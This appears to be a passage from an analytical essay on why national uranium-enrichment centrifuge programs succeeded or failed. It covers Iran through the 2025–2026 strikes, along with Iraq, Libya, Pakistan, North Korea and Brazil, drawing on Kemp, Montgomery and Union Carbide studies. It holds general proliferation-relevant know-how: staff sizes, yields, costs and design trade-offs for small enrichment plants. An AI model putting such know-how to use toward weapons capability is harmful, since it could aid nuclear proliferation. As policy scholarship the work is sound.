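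Some of the trouble was technical. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* reported in 2017 that the advanced centrifuges were still breaking and had problems with their carbon fibre bellows. It blamed technical and managerial difficulties without separating the two. The institute had some reason to stress the breakages, because it argued in the same document that Iran's enrichment made sense only as a weapons program, and commercial failure supported that argument. But bellows had also caused trouble in 1997, and in 2002 the contractor had redesigned the rotor to avoid them. Over thirty years Iran changed both the supplier and the material, but the problem remained.

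Iran's claimed outputs are also doubtful. It claims 6 SWU a year for the IR-2m and IR-4, but Voûte and Lincy cite estimates of 3 to 4 in operation. At that rate, each machine would still produce as much as four or five IR-1s.

In April 2021 Iran began using IR-4 and IR-6 machines to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapon grade. Aghazadeh had said on television fifteen years earlier that operators could feed enriched uranium back into the cascades to enrich it further. Reaching 60 per cent is therefore mainly evidence that Iran could run its cascades steadily. Iran had 17.7 kilograms of this material in November 2021 and about 440 by June 2025, an average increase of almost 10 kilograms a month.

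Iran did this while its workshops were under attack. In June 2021 a small drone hit the Karaj site, and Iran accused Israel. By that November, Karaj was making parts for advanced centrifuges again, according to a newspaper report cited by Radio Farda. Assembly may have suffered more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) examined a video of a temporary site and estimated that it could assemble between a few hundred and several hundred machines a year. The large assembly centre it temporarily replaced had been able to handle several thousand.

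Iran nevertheless had roughly 22,000 centrifuges in its declared plants by June 2025, of which about 18,000 were operating. In August 2021 it was running about 6,000 IR-1s and fewer than 2,000 newer machines. It also had thousands of IR-1s in storage, so not all of the increase came from new production. Even allowing generously for the stored machines, Iran's workshops must have made thousands of centrifuges in four years, under sanctions and at risk of attack.

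### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. The targets included the enrichment sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly all the machines at the three sites and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium there, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

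The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* is more cautious. It estimates that the strikes probably destroyed many of the 18,000 operating centrifuges, but that some of the nearly 4,000 idle ones may be salvageable because they are less vulnerable to a blast when not spinning. The two estimates seem to start from the same total and differ over the idle machines. Neither is based on an inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran passed a law that let it withhold cooperation, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in the months that followed they visited only the Bushehr power station.

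In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister said that no enrichment was taking place because the facilities had been attacked, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*. The IAEA could not confirm this, and said so again in a report that the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026) covered on 27 February 2026. The next day the United States and Israel started a second, longer war, in which they again hit nuclear sites.

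The attackers now went after factories and people as well as plants. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) quotes an Israeli security source as saying that "every link in the nuclear production chain is a target", from laboratory staff to the factories that made the laboratories' components. The European Council on Foreign Relations found damage at many of the sites where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, and put the number of scientists killed at 11 to 20. Iran also lost its only plant for making uranium hexafluoride, so it would have to rebuild the plant or use gas it already has.

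By mid-November 2026 nobody outside Iran had a reliable count of how many centrifuges had survived. In July, JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, described reports of an Israeli intelligence estimate that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Iran had announced in 2020 that the site would be a centrifuge assembly plant, and the IAEA has never inspected it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images showed work at the mountain that summer but no repairs at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan. If the Israeli estimate is right, either the claim that the 2025 strikes eliminated nearly all of Iran's centrifuges is wrong or Iran had made thousands that inspectors never saw. Israel had an interest in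 an alarming estimate, because the United States was then threatening to bomb the mountain.

Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission on 13 November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

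### Whether know-how survives bombing

Both sides of this dispute think Iran's nuclear program depends on what its people know. *Iran's nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, argues that force cannot erase "institutionalized scientific knowledge". *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi 2026), written for an American arms control group, makes a similar point about scientists' tacit knowledge. Israel evidently agrees that the program depends on these people, which is why it has been killing them. The two sides disagree about whether a bombing campaign can kill enough of them.

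The drawings are probably safe. Iran showed the IAEA electronic copies in 2003, and it has surely made more. The skill of making and running centrifuges is easier to destroy, but much of it may have survived the killings. Several of the dead whom Salem and Shalev describe worked for an organisation that Western governments accuse of research on nuclear weapons, and others were university professors. To build 22,000 centrifuges, Iran must also have trained many practical technicians and engineers of the kind Schaab found Iraq lacked. Israel has also killed low-level figures, but nobody has published a count of the machinists and assembly workers among the dead.

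If Collins is right that part of this knowledge belongs to a group, a workforce can also lose skill when its staff are scattered and its equipment is destroyed, even if everyone survives. Press TV's word "institutionalized" implies the same weakness, since institutions need buildings, suppliers and colleagues who can meet without fear of being bombed.

Iran has recovered from several interruptions. In 2006 it assembled and ran a full cascade within about two months of resuming work, after 27 months without feeding uranium into a centrifuge. It brought its newer centrifuge types into production after the limits of the 2015 agreement, and apparently restarted Karaj within five months of the drone attack. These recoveries are good evidence that the know-how does not fade in two or three years. But in each case most of the staff were alive and most of the workshops were standing, so the recoveries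 are a weak guide to what happens after a campaign against both staff and workshops.

Opinions inside Israel differ less than the public argument suggests. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks the strikes delayed the program significantly but that Iran retains what it needs to rebuild. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, told JNS in July that Iran had done very little nuclear work since the attacks. A government that expects new air strikes has good reason not to rebuild a visible plant, even if its engineers know how, so we can't conclude from this inactivity that Iran has lost the skill.

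Iran may also need far fewer centrifuges than it lost. A workshop as small as the temporary one of 2022, making 300 machines a year, would need decades to replace 18,000, but each year it could fill nearly two cascades of the size that Iran used for 60 per cent enrichment. The European Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium, much of which is probably buried at Isfahan, would be enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. If Iran can recover it, a few hundred good centrifuges would matter more than the ability to make thousands. The failure rate of newly built machines would be the best measure of how much skill the program has lost, but the IAEA has no inspectors at the sites where Iran might be building them.

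## Comparing centrifuge programs in some twenty countries

Iraq, Libya and Iran are well documented partly because all three hid their centrifuges from the IAEA, and inspectors, courts and intelligence agencies later pieced together what had happened. Countries that built centrifuges quietly in government laboratories left thinner records, and fewer people went looking for them. The struggles of these three programs therefore cannot show on their own that centrifuges are hard to build, because the programs that went well also have to be counted.

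The famous programs also used designs with a common origin. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the centrifuge's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iraq's drawings had the same European origin. If these designs were unusually hard to copy, all five countries would have had trouble with them, and anyone who studied only those five would attribute the trouble to centrifuges in general.

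### Kemp's count of the successes

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that his research covered 21 programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He thinks technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary engineering tools had improved while the machine stayed the same.

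By Kemp's count, fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his view that many or most developing countries could now do the same. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, draws on the same study in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He writes that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help, and that several of the others could have managed without it. Both figures can be right, because a country can get some help and still use few people. On either count, about two-thirds of the programs had a much easier time than the famous ones.

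Kemp also estimated that simple home-grown machines, all subcritical, took two years on average to complete, while Pakistan needed six years for its version of a copied supercritical design (reported in Montgomery, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*). He judged that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year (quoted in Milan, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025).

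The Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb program, dropped the centrifuge because its machines kept breaking down. After the war, German and Austrian scientists in Soviet custody helped to develop a short centrifuge that was far simpler than anything in the West. One of them, Gernot Zippe, moved to the University of Virginia in 1958 and reproduced it there, and a description of his work later became public. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, recommends Kemp's history of how the centrifuge went from a more or less abandoned method to the main proliferation worry of recent decades.

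Kemp has since traced the development of this Soviet-type machine in nine countries that were apparently not trying to build nuclear weapons at the time. Australia's program began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer, and had three to six researchers during its first three years. People who knew Brazil's early program estimated its staff at ten to twenty. Japan had far more industry than either country, but Kemp thought its centrifuge work suffered because junior engineers could not easily contradict their seniors.

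Kemp also tested whether programs developed the Soviet-type centrifuge faster if they had first built an older kind, like the one Jesse Beams developed, as Iraq did. On average they were 0.3 months faster than the others, with an uncertainty of 11.8 months either way. Iraqi officials had said that their Beams machine prepared them for the German designs, but the uncertainty is so large that Kemp's comparison neither supports nor refutes this. The comparison also does not account for how much each government wanted centrifuges, and Kemp lacked staff and budget figures for most of the programs.

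Those missing figures also make the two-year average less reliable, since a slow program may have lacked money rather than skill. The average also seems to measure how long a country needed to build a working machine, not a working plant. Iraq did well by that measure, because its engineers ran a centrifuge on uranium less than two years after they received the designs, but they never ran a cascade. In Brazil, much of the effort came after the first success. The president announced in 1987 that the country had enriched uranium, and by 1990 it probably had a cascade of about 300 good machines. The program eventually employed 100 to 150 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005, according to José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science secretary.

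A count of the people on a project also leaves out everyone they could turn to for help. An Australian engineer in the 1960s could order a part from a competent workshop, ask a metallurgist why it had cracked and hire a technician who already understood vacuum pumps. If part of the relevant knowledge belongs to a society, as Collins argues, six researchers in Sydney drew on the skills of many more people than six researchers in Tripoli could have.

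Some of the early successful programs also learned from experts in person. Staff from Union Carbide, the American company whose small team later built a cascade, toured Zippe's laboratory in July 1960. Britain's atomic energy authority sent its head of research for a briefing on Zippe's work, and he then restarted the British program. Collins's laser builders succeeded when they had this kind of contact, so neither case shows that a published description is enough. Australia and Japan are better tests, though their engineers may have had unrecorded informal contacts.

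Kemp's list may also omit failures. Researchers in Canada, Denmark and Poland were writing about isotope separation or centrifuges around 1960, and a small team in any of those countries could have tried to build a centrifuge, given up and left no trace. A secret program that fails can end in a court case or an inspection, but when a research project fails, its staff usually just move to other work. If there were many such projects, the true success rate is lower than two-thirds.

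### What Union Carbide expected

Kemp's other evidence comes from studies that the American and British governments long kept secret. Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960) wrote the best known, *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, at Union Carbide for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear weapons and nuclear power. They wrote that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant that could supply a few weapons. In the same month, a commission official estimated that twenty to thirty countries, besides West Germany and the United States, had the skills to develop the technology.

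In that sentence, Levin and his co-authors were repeating the conclusion of a company study from the previous December. Their own task was to estimate how long different kinds of country would need. The commission asked for the estimate on 15 February 1960, and they delivered the report on 26 February. They warned in their covering letter that they had no special qualifications for converting American requirements into those of other nations, and that they had not had time for a thorough study. They took the four years that they thought the United States would need and lengthened that period for countries with less industry.

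They also assumed that someone would develop a much better centrifuge within three years, although as far as they knew nobody had yet connected even two centrifuges successfully. They thought the poorest countries, such as Egypt or Cuba, would probably have to buy finished centrifuges and almost all the other equipment abroad, and bring in foreign advisers to help build and run the plant. Libya tried roughly this forty years later.

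Union Carbide revised its estimates in 1964, by which time it had built centrifuges itself. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives both sets:

| Kind of country | Examples | Years needed, 1960 estimate | Years needed without American knowledge, 1964 | Years needed with American knowledge, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
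| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Some industry | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 | About 9 | About 7 |
| Little industry | Egypt; in 1964 also Pakistan | 8, with foreign help | Not possible alone | About 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

The later figures are an early estimate of the know-how gap. Union Carbide thought technical knowledge of American work would save an industrial country three of the eight years it would otherwise need, and a country with some industry about two of nine. The summary does not specify whether this knowledge would come from documents or from people, so the estimate covers secret and tacit knowledge together.

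Between the two studies, Union Carbide's engineers raised their estimate for an industrial country working alone from five years to eight. This is odd, because their own work had gone well. According to Kemp, a team of no more than fifteen people learned within fifteen months to make every component of the centrifuge and ran a small cascade. Perhaps the engineers had discovered how much they owed to Zippe and to their company's long experience with uranium. Or they may have had a more advanced machine in mind, since the censors removed its speed from the 1964 summary.

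Union Carbide's forecast was roughly right for Pakistan. It had put Pakistan among the countries with the least industry, which it expected to need about nine years even with advisers and imported equipment. Khan took the designs in the mid-1970s, and American intelligence believed that Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by 1986, about a decade later. Libya would also have taken about ten years, starting in 1997, if the inspectors' forecast was right. Iran took about twice as long as either, so the estimate was a poor guess for Iran.

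### When help slows the recipient

Many scholars who stress know-how have focused on what happens when countries get outside help. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, was writing about tacit knowledge in nuclear programs by 2005, and his 2013 chapter on foreign assistance is titled *Stop Helping Me*. His recent essay divides the spread of a technology into four stages, in which a country gains access to it, puts it to use, reorganises its existing work around it, and then faces other countries' responses. Khan's customers got through the first stage quickly and ran into trouble in the other three.

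Montgomery argues that Khan's help did harm in several ways. The plans did not include the designers' reasons for choosing a particular material or degree of precision, so buyers could not tell what they could safely change. The design depended on the suppliers and skilled engineers of an industrial country. Because the buyers could not make the parts themselves, they relied on a foreign network that might fail to deliver. He adds that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, which fits Pakistan better than Libya, whose set looked complete to inspectors.

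The help also made the programs easier to detect and sabotage. Since Khan's customers all used similar parts, an intelligence agency that learned to recognise them in one country could look for them in others. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and Montgomery writes that they tracked the cargo of the BBC China from the factory. Knowledge of the design also helped the makers of Stuxnet. Delays caused in this way had nothing to do with skill, because a perfectly competent customer would have been just as exposed.

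Statistical work has not settled whether nuclear assistance speeds programs up. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) is the source of a commonly used list of sensitive transfers, meaning help with enrichment, plutonium separation or weapon design. Montgomery takes from it a count of at least fourteen transfers between 1958 and 2002. He cites Kroenig for the usual view that Khan's network accelerated proliferation, but concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed it. Fourteen transfers are a small sample for deciding between these views, and the recipients were far from a random selection of countries.

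Made-up figures show how large the resulting error could be. Suppose help saves any country two years, a strong country needs three years on its own and a weak one needs nine, and every weak country but no strong one gets help. The weak countries will then take seven years and the strong ones three, so help will appear to add four years when it actually saves two. Montgomery recognises half of this problem when he notes that the countries that seek assistance are often the ones least able to use it. But that observation also undermines the comparison between Pakistan's six years and the home-grown programs' two, since many of the home-grown programs were in richer countries.

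The comparison can also overstate the effect of assistance. Governments that buy secret enrichment technology usually want a bomb more than other governments do. If they succeed more often, a statistician may credit the assistance with an effect that came from their determination.

Other scholars think management matters more than technology. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, has asked why so few of the states that could build nuclear weapons have done so. His book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) argues that programs do well when political leaders respect their scientists' professional independence, and badly when leaders interfere. Braut-Hegghammer blames Libya's failure on the weakness of the state, and thinks the same weakness held Iraq back.

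These two explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice. Hymans's implies that Saddam Hussein should have left his engineers alone, while Braut-Hegghammer's implies that Gaddafi needed officials who could check what his scientists told him. Iraq's record partly supports both. Obeidi agreed to impossible deadlines out of fear, and nobody outside his group seems to have questioned a factory for thousands of centrifuges that had no tested prototype.

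### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan's program is hard to explain if good management is essential. Montgomery describes harmful competition between its uranium and plutonium programs and almost no oversight of Khan. He counts this as poor governance, but on Hymans's theory Khan's freedom might have helped. The results suggest that it both helped and hurt. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that Pakistan had made 14,000 centrifuges when its plant at Kahuta started up in the early 1980s but had only 1,000 running. A cautious finance ministry overseeing Khan might have stopped him from making the other 13,000, but it might also have delayed the first 1,000.

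If all the idle machines were defective, the yield was about 7 per cent. In the earlier illustration of a centrifuge that needs a hundred independent steps, a workshop with that yield gets each step right a little over 97 per cent of the time. But some of the idle machines may have been waiting for piping, gas or trained operators, so 7 per cent is the lowest plausible figure. About 3,000 machines were running by 1991, according to American intelligence.

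The staff at Kahuta was also much larger than Union Carbide had expected. The 1960 report assumed that a country with little industry could operate a plant of the newer kind, making 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, with about 230 people. Kahuta employed 7,000, including 2,000 scientists and researchers, and its 3,000 machines could make between 45 and 100 kilograms a year. That is about thirty times as many people, though the figures are not strictly comparable because some Kahuta employees did other work. Pakistan evidently used far more labour and material to get its uranium than Kemp's frugal programs did.

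Khan's designs also displaced Pakistan's plan for a simpler, subcritical centrifuge with a single-piece rotor. Pakistan had to redo all its enrichment plans when it adopted his longer machine. Nobody can know how the simpler centrifuge would have turned out. Even if it had taken four years, twice the average, Pakistan would have finished two years earlier than it did, though with machines that produced less.

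North Korea's success is the hardest for Khan's critics to explain. In late 2010 Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, described a centrifuge plant he had visited there. A North Korean engineer told him that its 2,000 centrifuges were not P-1s, and the Washington Institute thought they were probably P-2s. So North Korea had apparently mastered the P-2, whose steel rotor an Iranian contractor had decided Iran could not make. Montgomery thinks North Korea was making the parts itself by about 2009, and he attributes its success to choosing the better design and moving quickly to domestic production.

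North Korea may also have had teachers. Khan claimed that Pakistan had helped North Korea with machinery, drawings and technical advice for at least six years, and that North Korea might have had 3,000 or more centrifuges by 2002. He had a motive to exaggerate, because he wanted to show that others in Pakistan shared responsibility for what he had sold. But if even the claim about advice is true, Pakistan gave North Korea continuing contact with people who had run centrifuges, which Libya said it never got.

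Foreigners know much less about how North Korea achieved this success. A team interviewed by MIT News searched North Korean technical publications for hints, and used propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and official awards to workers to choose which factories to study. Researchers can tell from such evidence that a capability is emerging, but not when the work began or how many rotors broke, so nobody can say whether North Korea learned faster than Iran or just hid its failures better.

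### Six programs and five explanations

The table gives judgements of how well each of the main explanations for delay fits the record of the six best-known programs.

| | Missing tacit knowledge | Poor management | Over-ambitious design | Outside interference | Weak motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Strong until the Germans came, then partial | Strong: fear and impossible deadlines | Partial: nobody could make the steel rotors | Strong from August 1990 | None |
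| Libya | Strong: three years to run a finished machine | Strong | Partial: ordered thousands of L-2s untested | Weak until late 2003 | Plausible |
| Iran | Partial: little success for nine years | Partial: staff shortages and changes of managers | Strong: a poor machine with troublesome bellows | Strong from 2009 | Plausible before 1999 |
| Pakistan | Partial | Partial: waste and rivalry | Strong | Weak | None |
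| Brazil | Partial: trouble with steel rotors | Little evidence | Partial until it changed material | Weak | Plausible for weapons, not for centrifuges |
| North Korea | Weak if Pakistan sent advice | Little evidence | Weak: it succeeded with the harder type | Weak | None |

If missing tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, experienced people should have made a difference where extra documents did not. Libya and North Korea come closest to a test of this, because both got P-2 centrifuge designs from the same source. Libya had full manuals but no practical training and never ran a P-2, while North Korea apparently had years of advice and built a plant. But other differences could also explain these outcomes. North Korea wanted the bomb more and made its own parts, and Libya's order arrived without rotors.

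Poor management should affect easy tasks as well as hard ones. It did in Iraq, where large, stationary separators performed almost as badly as one might have expected centrifuges to, and in Libya, where laboratories could not keep their instruments working. Iran fits this explanation less well, because its progress sped up sharply after 2006 without obvious institutional reform.

The effect of an over-ambitious design is easiest to test within a single country, because the workshops and the government stay the same. Iran's first engineers struggled with the P-1 for over a decade. The contractor who simplified the P-2 took about a year, by his own account, to make and spin seven machines. This is the best evidence that a simpler machine saves time, but his start date is in doubt, he never ran them with uranium, and by 2002 Iran had fifteen years' experience with centrifuges.

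If foreign governments caused a program's delay, its progress should follow their actions, as it did with the 1990 embargo on Iraq and the sanctions on Iran's steel. Pakistan and Brazil show that foreign opposition alone does not always stop a program. The United States made only a half-hearted effort to stop Pakistan because it had other Cold War priorities. Brazil bought German centrifuges for research in the 1950s, although the State Department thought its access to them "contrary to U.S. interests", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Many of the countries Kemp counts as successful were American allies that faced no embargo, which may have saved them time regardless of how hard the centrifuge was to build.

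Brazil also helps separate motivation from the other explanations. Montgomery places it among the countries that never had a clear reason to carry a weapons program through, yet it produced a cascade of several hundred machines. A navy or an energy ministry can want enriched uranium whether or not the president wants a bomb. Doubts about the bomb therefore explain Libya's failure to connect nine centrifuges only if they also led Libya to neglect the engineers, which they may have done.

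Some of the same Germans advised both Brazil and Iraq, and Brazil's later carbon-fibre machine appears to have been very similar to the one they helped Iraq design. By 1990 Brazil had a few hundred working centrifuges, while Iraq had one on test. Brazil had started earlier and nobody bombed it, so the comparison mildly supports the view that Iraq could have built a cascade if not for the war.

### Why the shortcut can be slower

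Kemp and Montgomery seem to disagree about how hard centrifuges are to build, mostly because they describe different machines. Kemp's quick programs developed a short, simple centrifuge at home, while Montgomery's slow ones copied a longer and more productive design from abroad. Both men can be right if copying an advanced machine takes more know-how than developing a simple one. Montgomery uses Kemp's figures of two and six years to make his point.

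The better design depends on how reliably the workshop performs each step. To extend the earlier illustration, which used invented percentages, suppose the simple centrifuge needs 50 independent steps and the advanced one 100, and that the advanced one produces four times as much when it works. If a workshop gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of its simple machines and 37 per cent of its advanced ones will work, so the advanced design produces about 2.4 times as much per machine built. At 97 per cent, the yields fall to 22 and 5 per cent, and the simple design produces slightly more. At 95 per cent, the simple design produces more than three times as much as the advanced one.

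The more productive machine is therefore a good choice for Urenco but a poor one for a weak workshop, even if both have identical drawings. Buyers like Libya had the most to lose from the advanced design and were the least able to see why. Sellers also have an incentive to praise the output of a working machine and say little about how many defective ones the customer will make.

Engineers who design their own centrifuge also know the reason for every specification, and they can choose a shape that their machine tools can produce. When a part fails, they understand the design well enough to change it. Iraq's engineers, working from other people's designs, ordered parts that were more precise than necessary. A home-grown program still has to acquire tacit knowledge, but it does so gradually, from failures its engineers have some chance of understanding.

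Two cases count against this explanation. North Korea seems to have gone straight to the harder of Khan's machines and succeeded. Iraq's engineers built a Beams machine from the open literature, but it never enriched uranium. Obeidi has also said he obtained a copy of Zippe's report on the Soviet-type machine, the same public description that Kemp thinks was enough for others. His program paid German experts for something better instead of persisting with Zippe's design. That may have been a mistake, or it may have been a fair judgement of what Iraqi workshops could do without a teacher.

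Kemp's answer, which he gave to MIT News, is that a state still has to know how to run a research and development program, and that this is hard. He named Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their institutions. This is plausible, but if every failure is blamed on bad institutions, no program could count as evidence that the technology is hard. To test his claim properly, someone would have to rate each country's institutions before looking at how its centrifuges turned out.

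His critics have the same problem in reverse, because they draw most of their lessons from Iraq, Libya and Iran and can describe almost any delay as a sign of missing knowledge or bad government. Five years into the Pakistani or Iranian program, a prediction that it would fail would have been wrong. Pakistan had both faults and still produced highly enriched uranium within about a decade, and Iran, whose program Montgomery also considers badly governed, eventually ran some 18,000 centrifuges.

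Kemp's concession narrows the dispute to which states matter. He expects weak institutions to stop only a small subset of future proliferators, and that may be true of states in general. But Montgomery, drawing on several studies of regime type, argues that governments built around one ruler and his personal ties seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others and to succeed less often. Sweden could build centrifuges but did not turn them into a weapons program, while Libya wanted the weapons but could not run nine machines together. If that pattern holds, the average country's ability is a poor guide to the danger, because the countries most able to build a plant are the least likely to want a bomb. Export controls can then still delay the rest, and Kemp accepts that they make a weak institution's problems worse. However, North Korea has built thousands of centrifuges, even though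 it has been ruled since its foundation by a family that tolerates no rivals.

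## Whether cheaper manufacturing closes the gap

Kemp claims that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge, partly because ordinary engineering tools have improved. If engineers learn mostly by breaking things, cheaper tools should help even a weak workshop, because it can afford to break more. How much they help depends on whether the workshop was short of money.

### What a failed attempt costs

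If a team must fail N times before it masters a process, and each failure costs c, closing the know-how gap costs N times c. Cheaper attempts reduce that cost even if the engineers learn no faster. In an invented example, a team that must wreck 200 rotors at $50,000 each spends $10 million on failures. If better tools cut the cost of a rotor to $5,000, the same 200 failures cost $1 million.

The program also has to pay its engineers. Suppose they cost $2 million a year and can test and examine one rotor a week, so 200 failures take nearly four years. Suppose also that a foreign government has a 2 per cent chance of discovering the work each month. The table shows what happens if rotors become ten times cheaper, or if the team needs only half as many failures.

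| | Failed rotors | Staff | Total | Time | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 failures at $50,000 | $10.0m | $7.7m | $17.7m | 3.8 years | 61% |
| 200 failures at $5,000 | $1.0m | $7.7m | $8.7m | 3.8 years | 61% |
| 100 failures at $50,000 | $5.0m | $3.8m | $8.8m | 1.9 years | 37% |

Cheaper rotors and fewer failures each save almost the same amount of money here. But cheaper rotors don't shorten the program, so they don't reduce the risk that someone will find it and bomb it.

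A government in a hurry could run four teams at once and get through 200 failures in under a year. It would need four times as many good engineers, and each team would start many of its tests before hearing what the others had learned, so the total number of failures would probably rise. A larger operation is also easier to notice. If each machine has several faults, a workshop learns little from any one crash, and it may have to go through so many failures that even very cheap rotors wouldn't be enough.

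The three programs rarely lacked money. Libya's buyers told Khan they would pay whatever it cost, and Iraq paid its German experts far less than the price of one factory building. But Iraq's engineers lost about a year waiting for rotors made by others, and Iran ran short of a particular steel. A cheap way of making rotors at home would have helped Iraq mainly by letting its engineers start working through their failures sooner.

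### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The largest fall in the cost of enrichment came from switching from gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, to centrifuges. In a passage that Milan quotes, Kemp compares a small centrifuge plant with the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp's centrifuge plant would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He thought that in 2014 it might cost "as little as $20 million".

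This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of cheaper manufacturing. Oak Ridge was the first plant of its kind, and the Americans built it in wartime haste and on a far larger scale. Kemp also dates the transformation to the 1960s, before computers controlled most machine tools. Most of the saving therefore came from a better machine, and better tools for making that machine added to it.

Kemp does not itemise the $20 million in that passage, but dividing it among the 1,500 to 3,750 machines that a one-bomb-a-year plant needs gives roughly $5,300 to $13,000 per machine, including a share of the building and piping. Libya ordered 10,000 machines for $100 million to $200 million, or $10,000 to $20,000 each, and that price included much of the other equipment and the sellers' profit. So Kemp's figure is believable for people who already know how to build the plant.

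It leaves little room for learning, because the 200 failures in the illustration would nearly double the cost. Brazil's program had cost about $250 million by 2005, although that paid for more than two decades of work. The price of a centrifuge plant also excludes the uranium hexafluoride, which Libya never managed to make, and the weapon itself.

### Machine tools and carbon fibre

In Arms Control Wonk's *PCS* (2009), Geoff Forden, a weapons analyst at MIT, distinguished foreign help with a product, such as a sample missile, from help with the production line that makes it. How quickly a country can absorb either depends on what its engineers already know. Iraq spent about 15 years trying to copy Soviet missile engines from samples, then gave up and imported several hundred. Measuring the parts of a sample doesn't show how far each measurement may safely vary. Forden thought that buying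 a turnkey plant worked best, and he named Khan as the most famous seller of them. Libya's unopened boxes are evidence against that, at least for a buyer whose seller doesn't finish the delivery. If a machine tool really contains a craftsman's skill, buying the tool is a way to buy part of the production line.

Computer-controlled machining replaces some of a machinist's skill. A machinist used to guide the cutter by eye and feel, whereas a program moves it the same way every time, and another workshop with the same equipment can copy the program. But someone still has to write the program, deciding the order of the cuts and how to hold a delicate part, and someone has to recognise a bad result. Automation would therefore have replaced the machine operators Iraq already had, but not the people who could plan the machining, whom Schaab found missing.

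Libya's experience fits this. It got both precision tools and training in computer-controlled machining, but there is no record of its workshop producing centrifuge parts. However, Libya gave up its program only two years after the tools arrived, so this is weak evidence about what it could have made with them.

Measuring instruments may replace more skill than cutting tools do. The engineers at Rashdiya could not work out why their first centrifuge ran slowly until they imported a balancing machine. An experienced builder would probably have suspected the problem, but a novice could measure it with the right instrument.

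Carbon fibre changes which skills a program needs. Nobody has to form very strong steel into a thin, even tube, which H+H failed to do, but someone has to design the winding, and even Iraq's automatic winding machine needed an expert to program it. Other skills move to the companies that make the fibre, and export controls cover some of their products. In Iran, carbon fibre helped with the rotor but did not solve the problem of joining sections, since later machines had trouble with their carbon-fibre bellows.

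### 3D printing

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital file. Because this automates much of the work, some analysts expected it to make drawings and craftsmen much less important. Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb*, wrote that the process "takes most of the skill out of fabrication". They warned that a country with a printer and the right files could make many of the specialised parts for a nuclear program quickly and cheaply, before anyone noticed, though this potential had not yet fully materialised. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Additive Manufacturing Fact Sheet* (2023) describes a similar main worry, that enrichment equipment will become easier to produce, and notes that people can send files abroad without shipping anything.

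Nelson (2015) replied to Volpe and Kroenig within six weeks in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*. She pointed out that printed parts need extensive finishing before they work, which takes expertise, and that engineers were still developing the methods. Engineers had also struggled to give printed maraging steel the same properties as conventionally made steel. Export controls already covered maraging steel powder. She worried more about printed guns. In 2013 the State Department told an American group to take its files for printable handguns off the internet, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

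The handgun files show how fast explicit knowledge can spread once it is digital, and a file for a centrifuge part would spread just as easily. But Libya already had complete drawings on compact disc and still did not get a working cascade. A printing file is more useful than a drawing only if it also contains some of the maker's skill.

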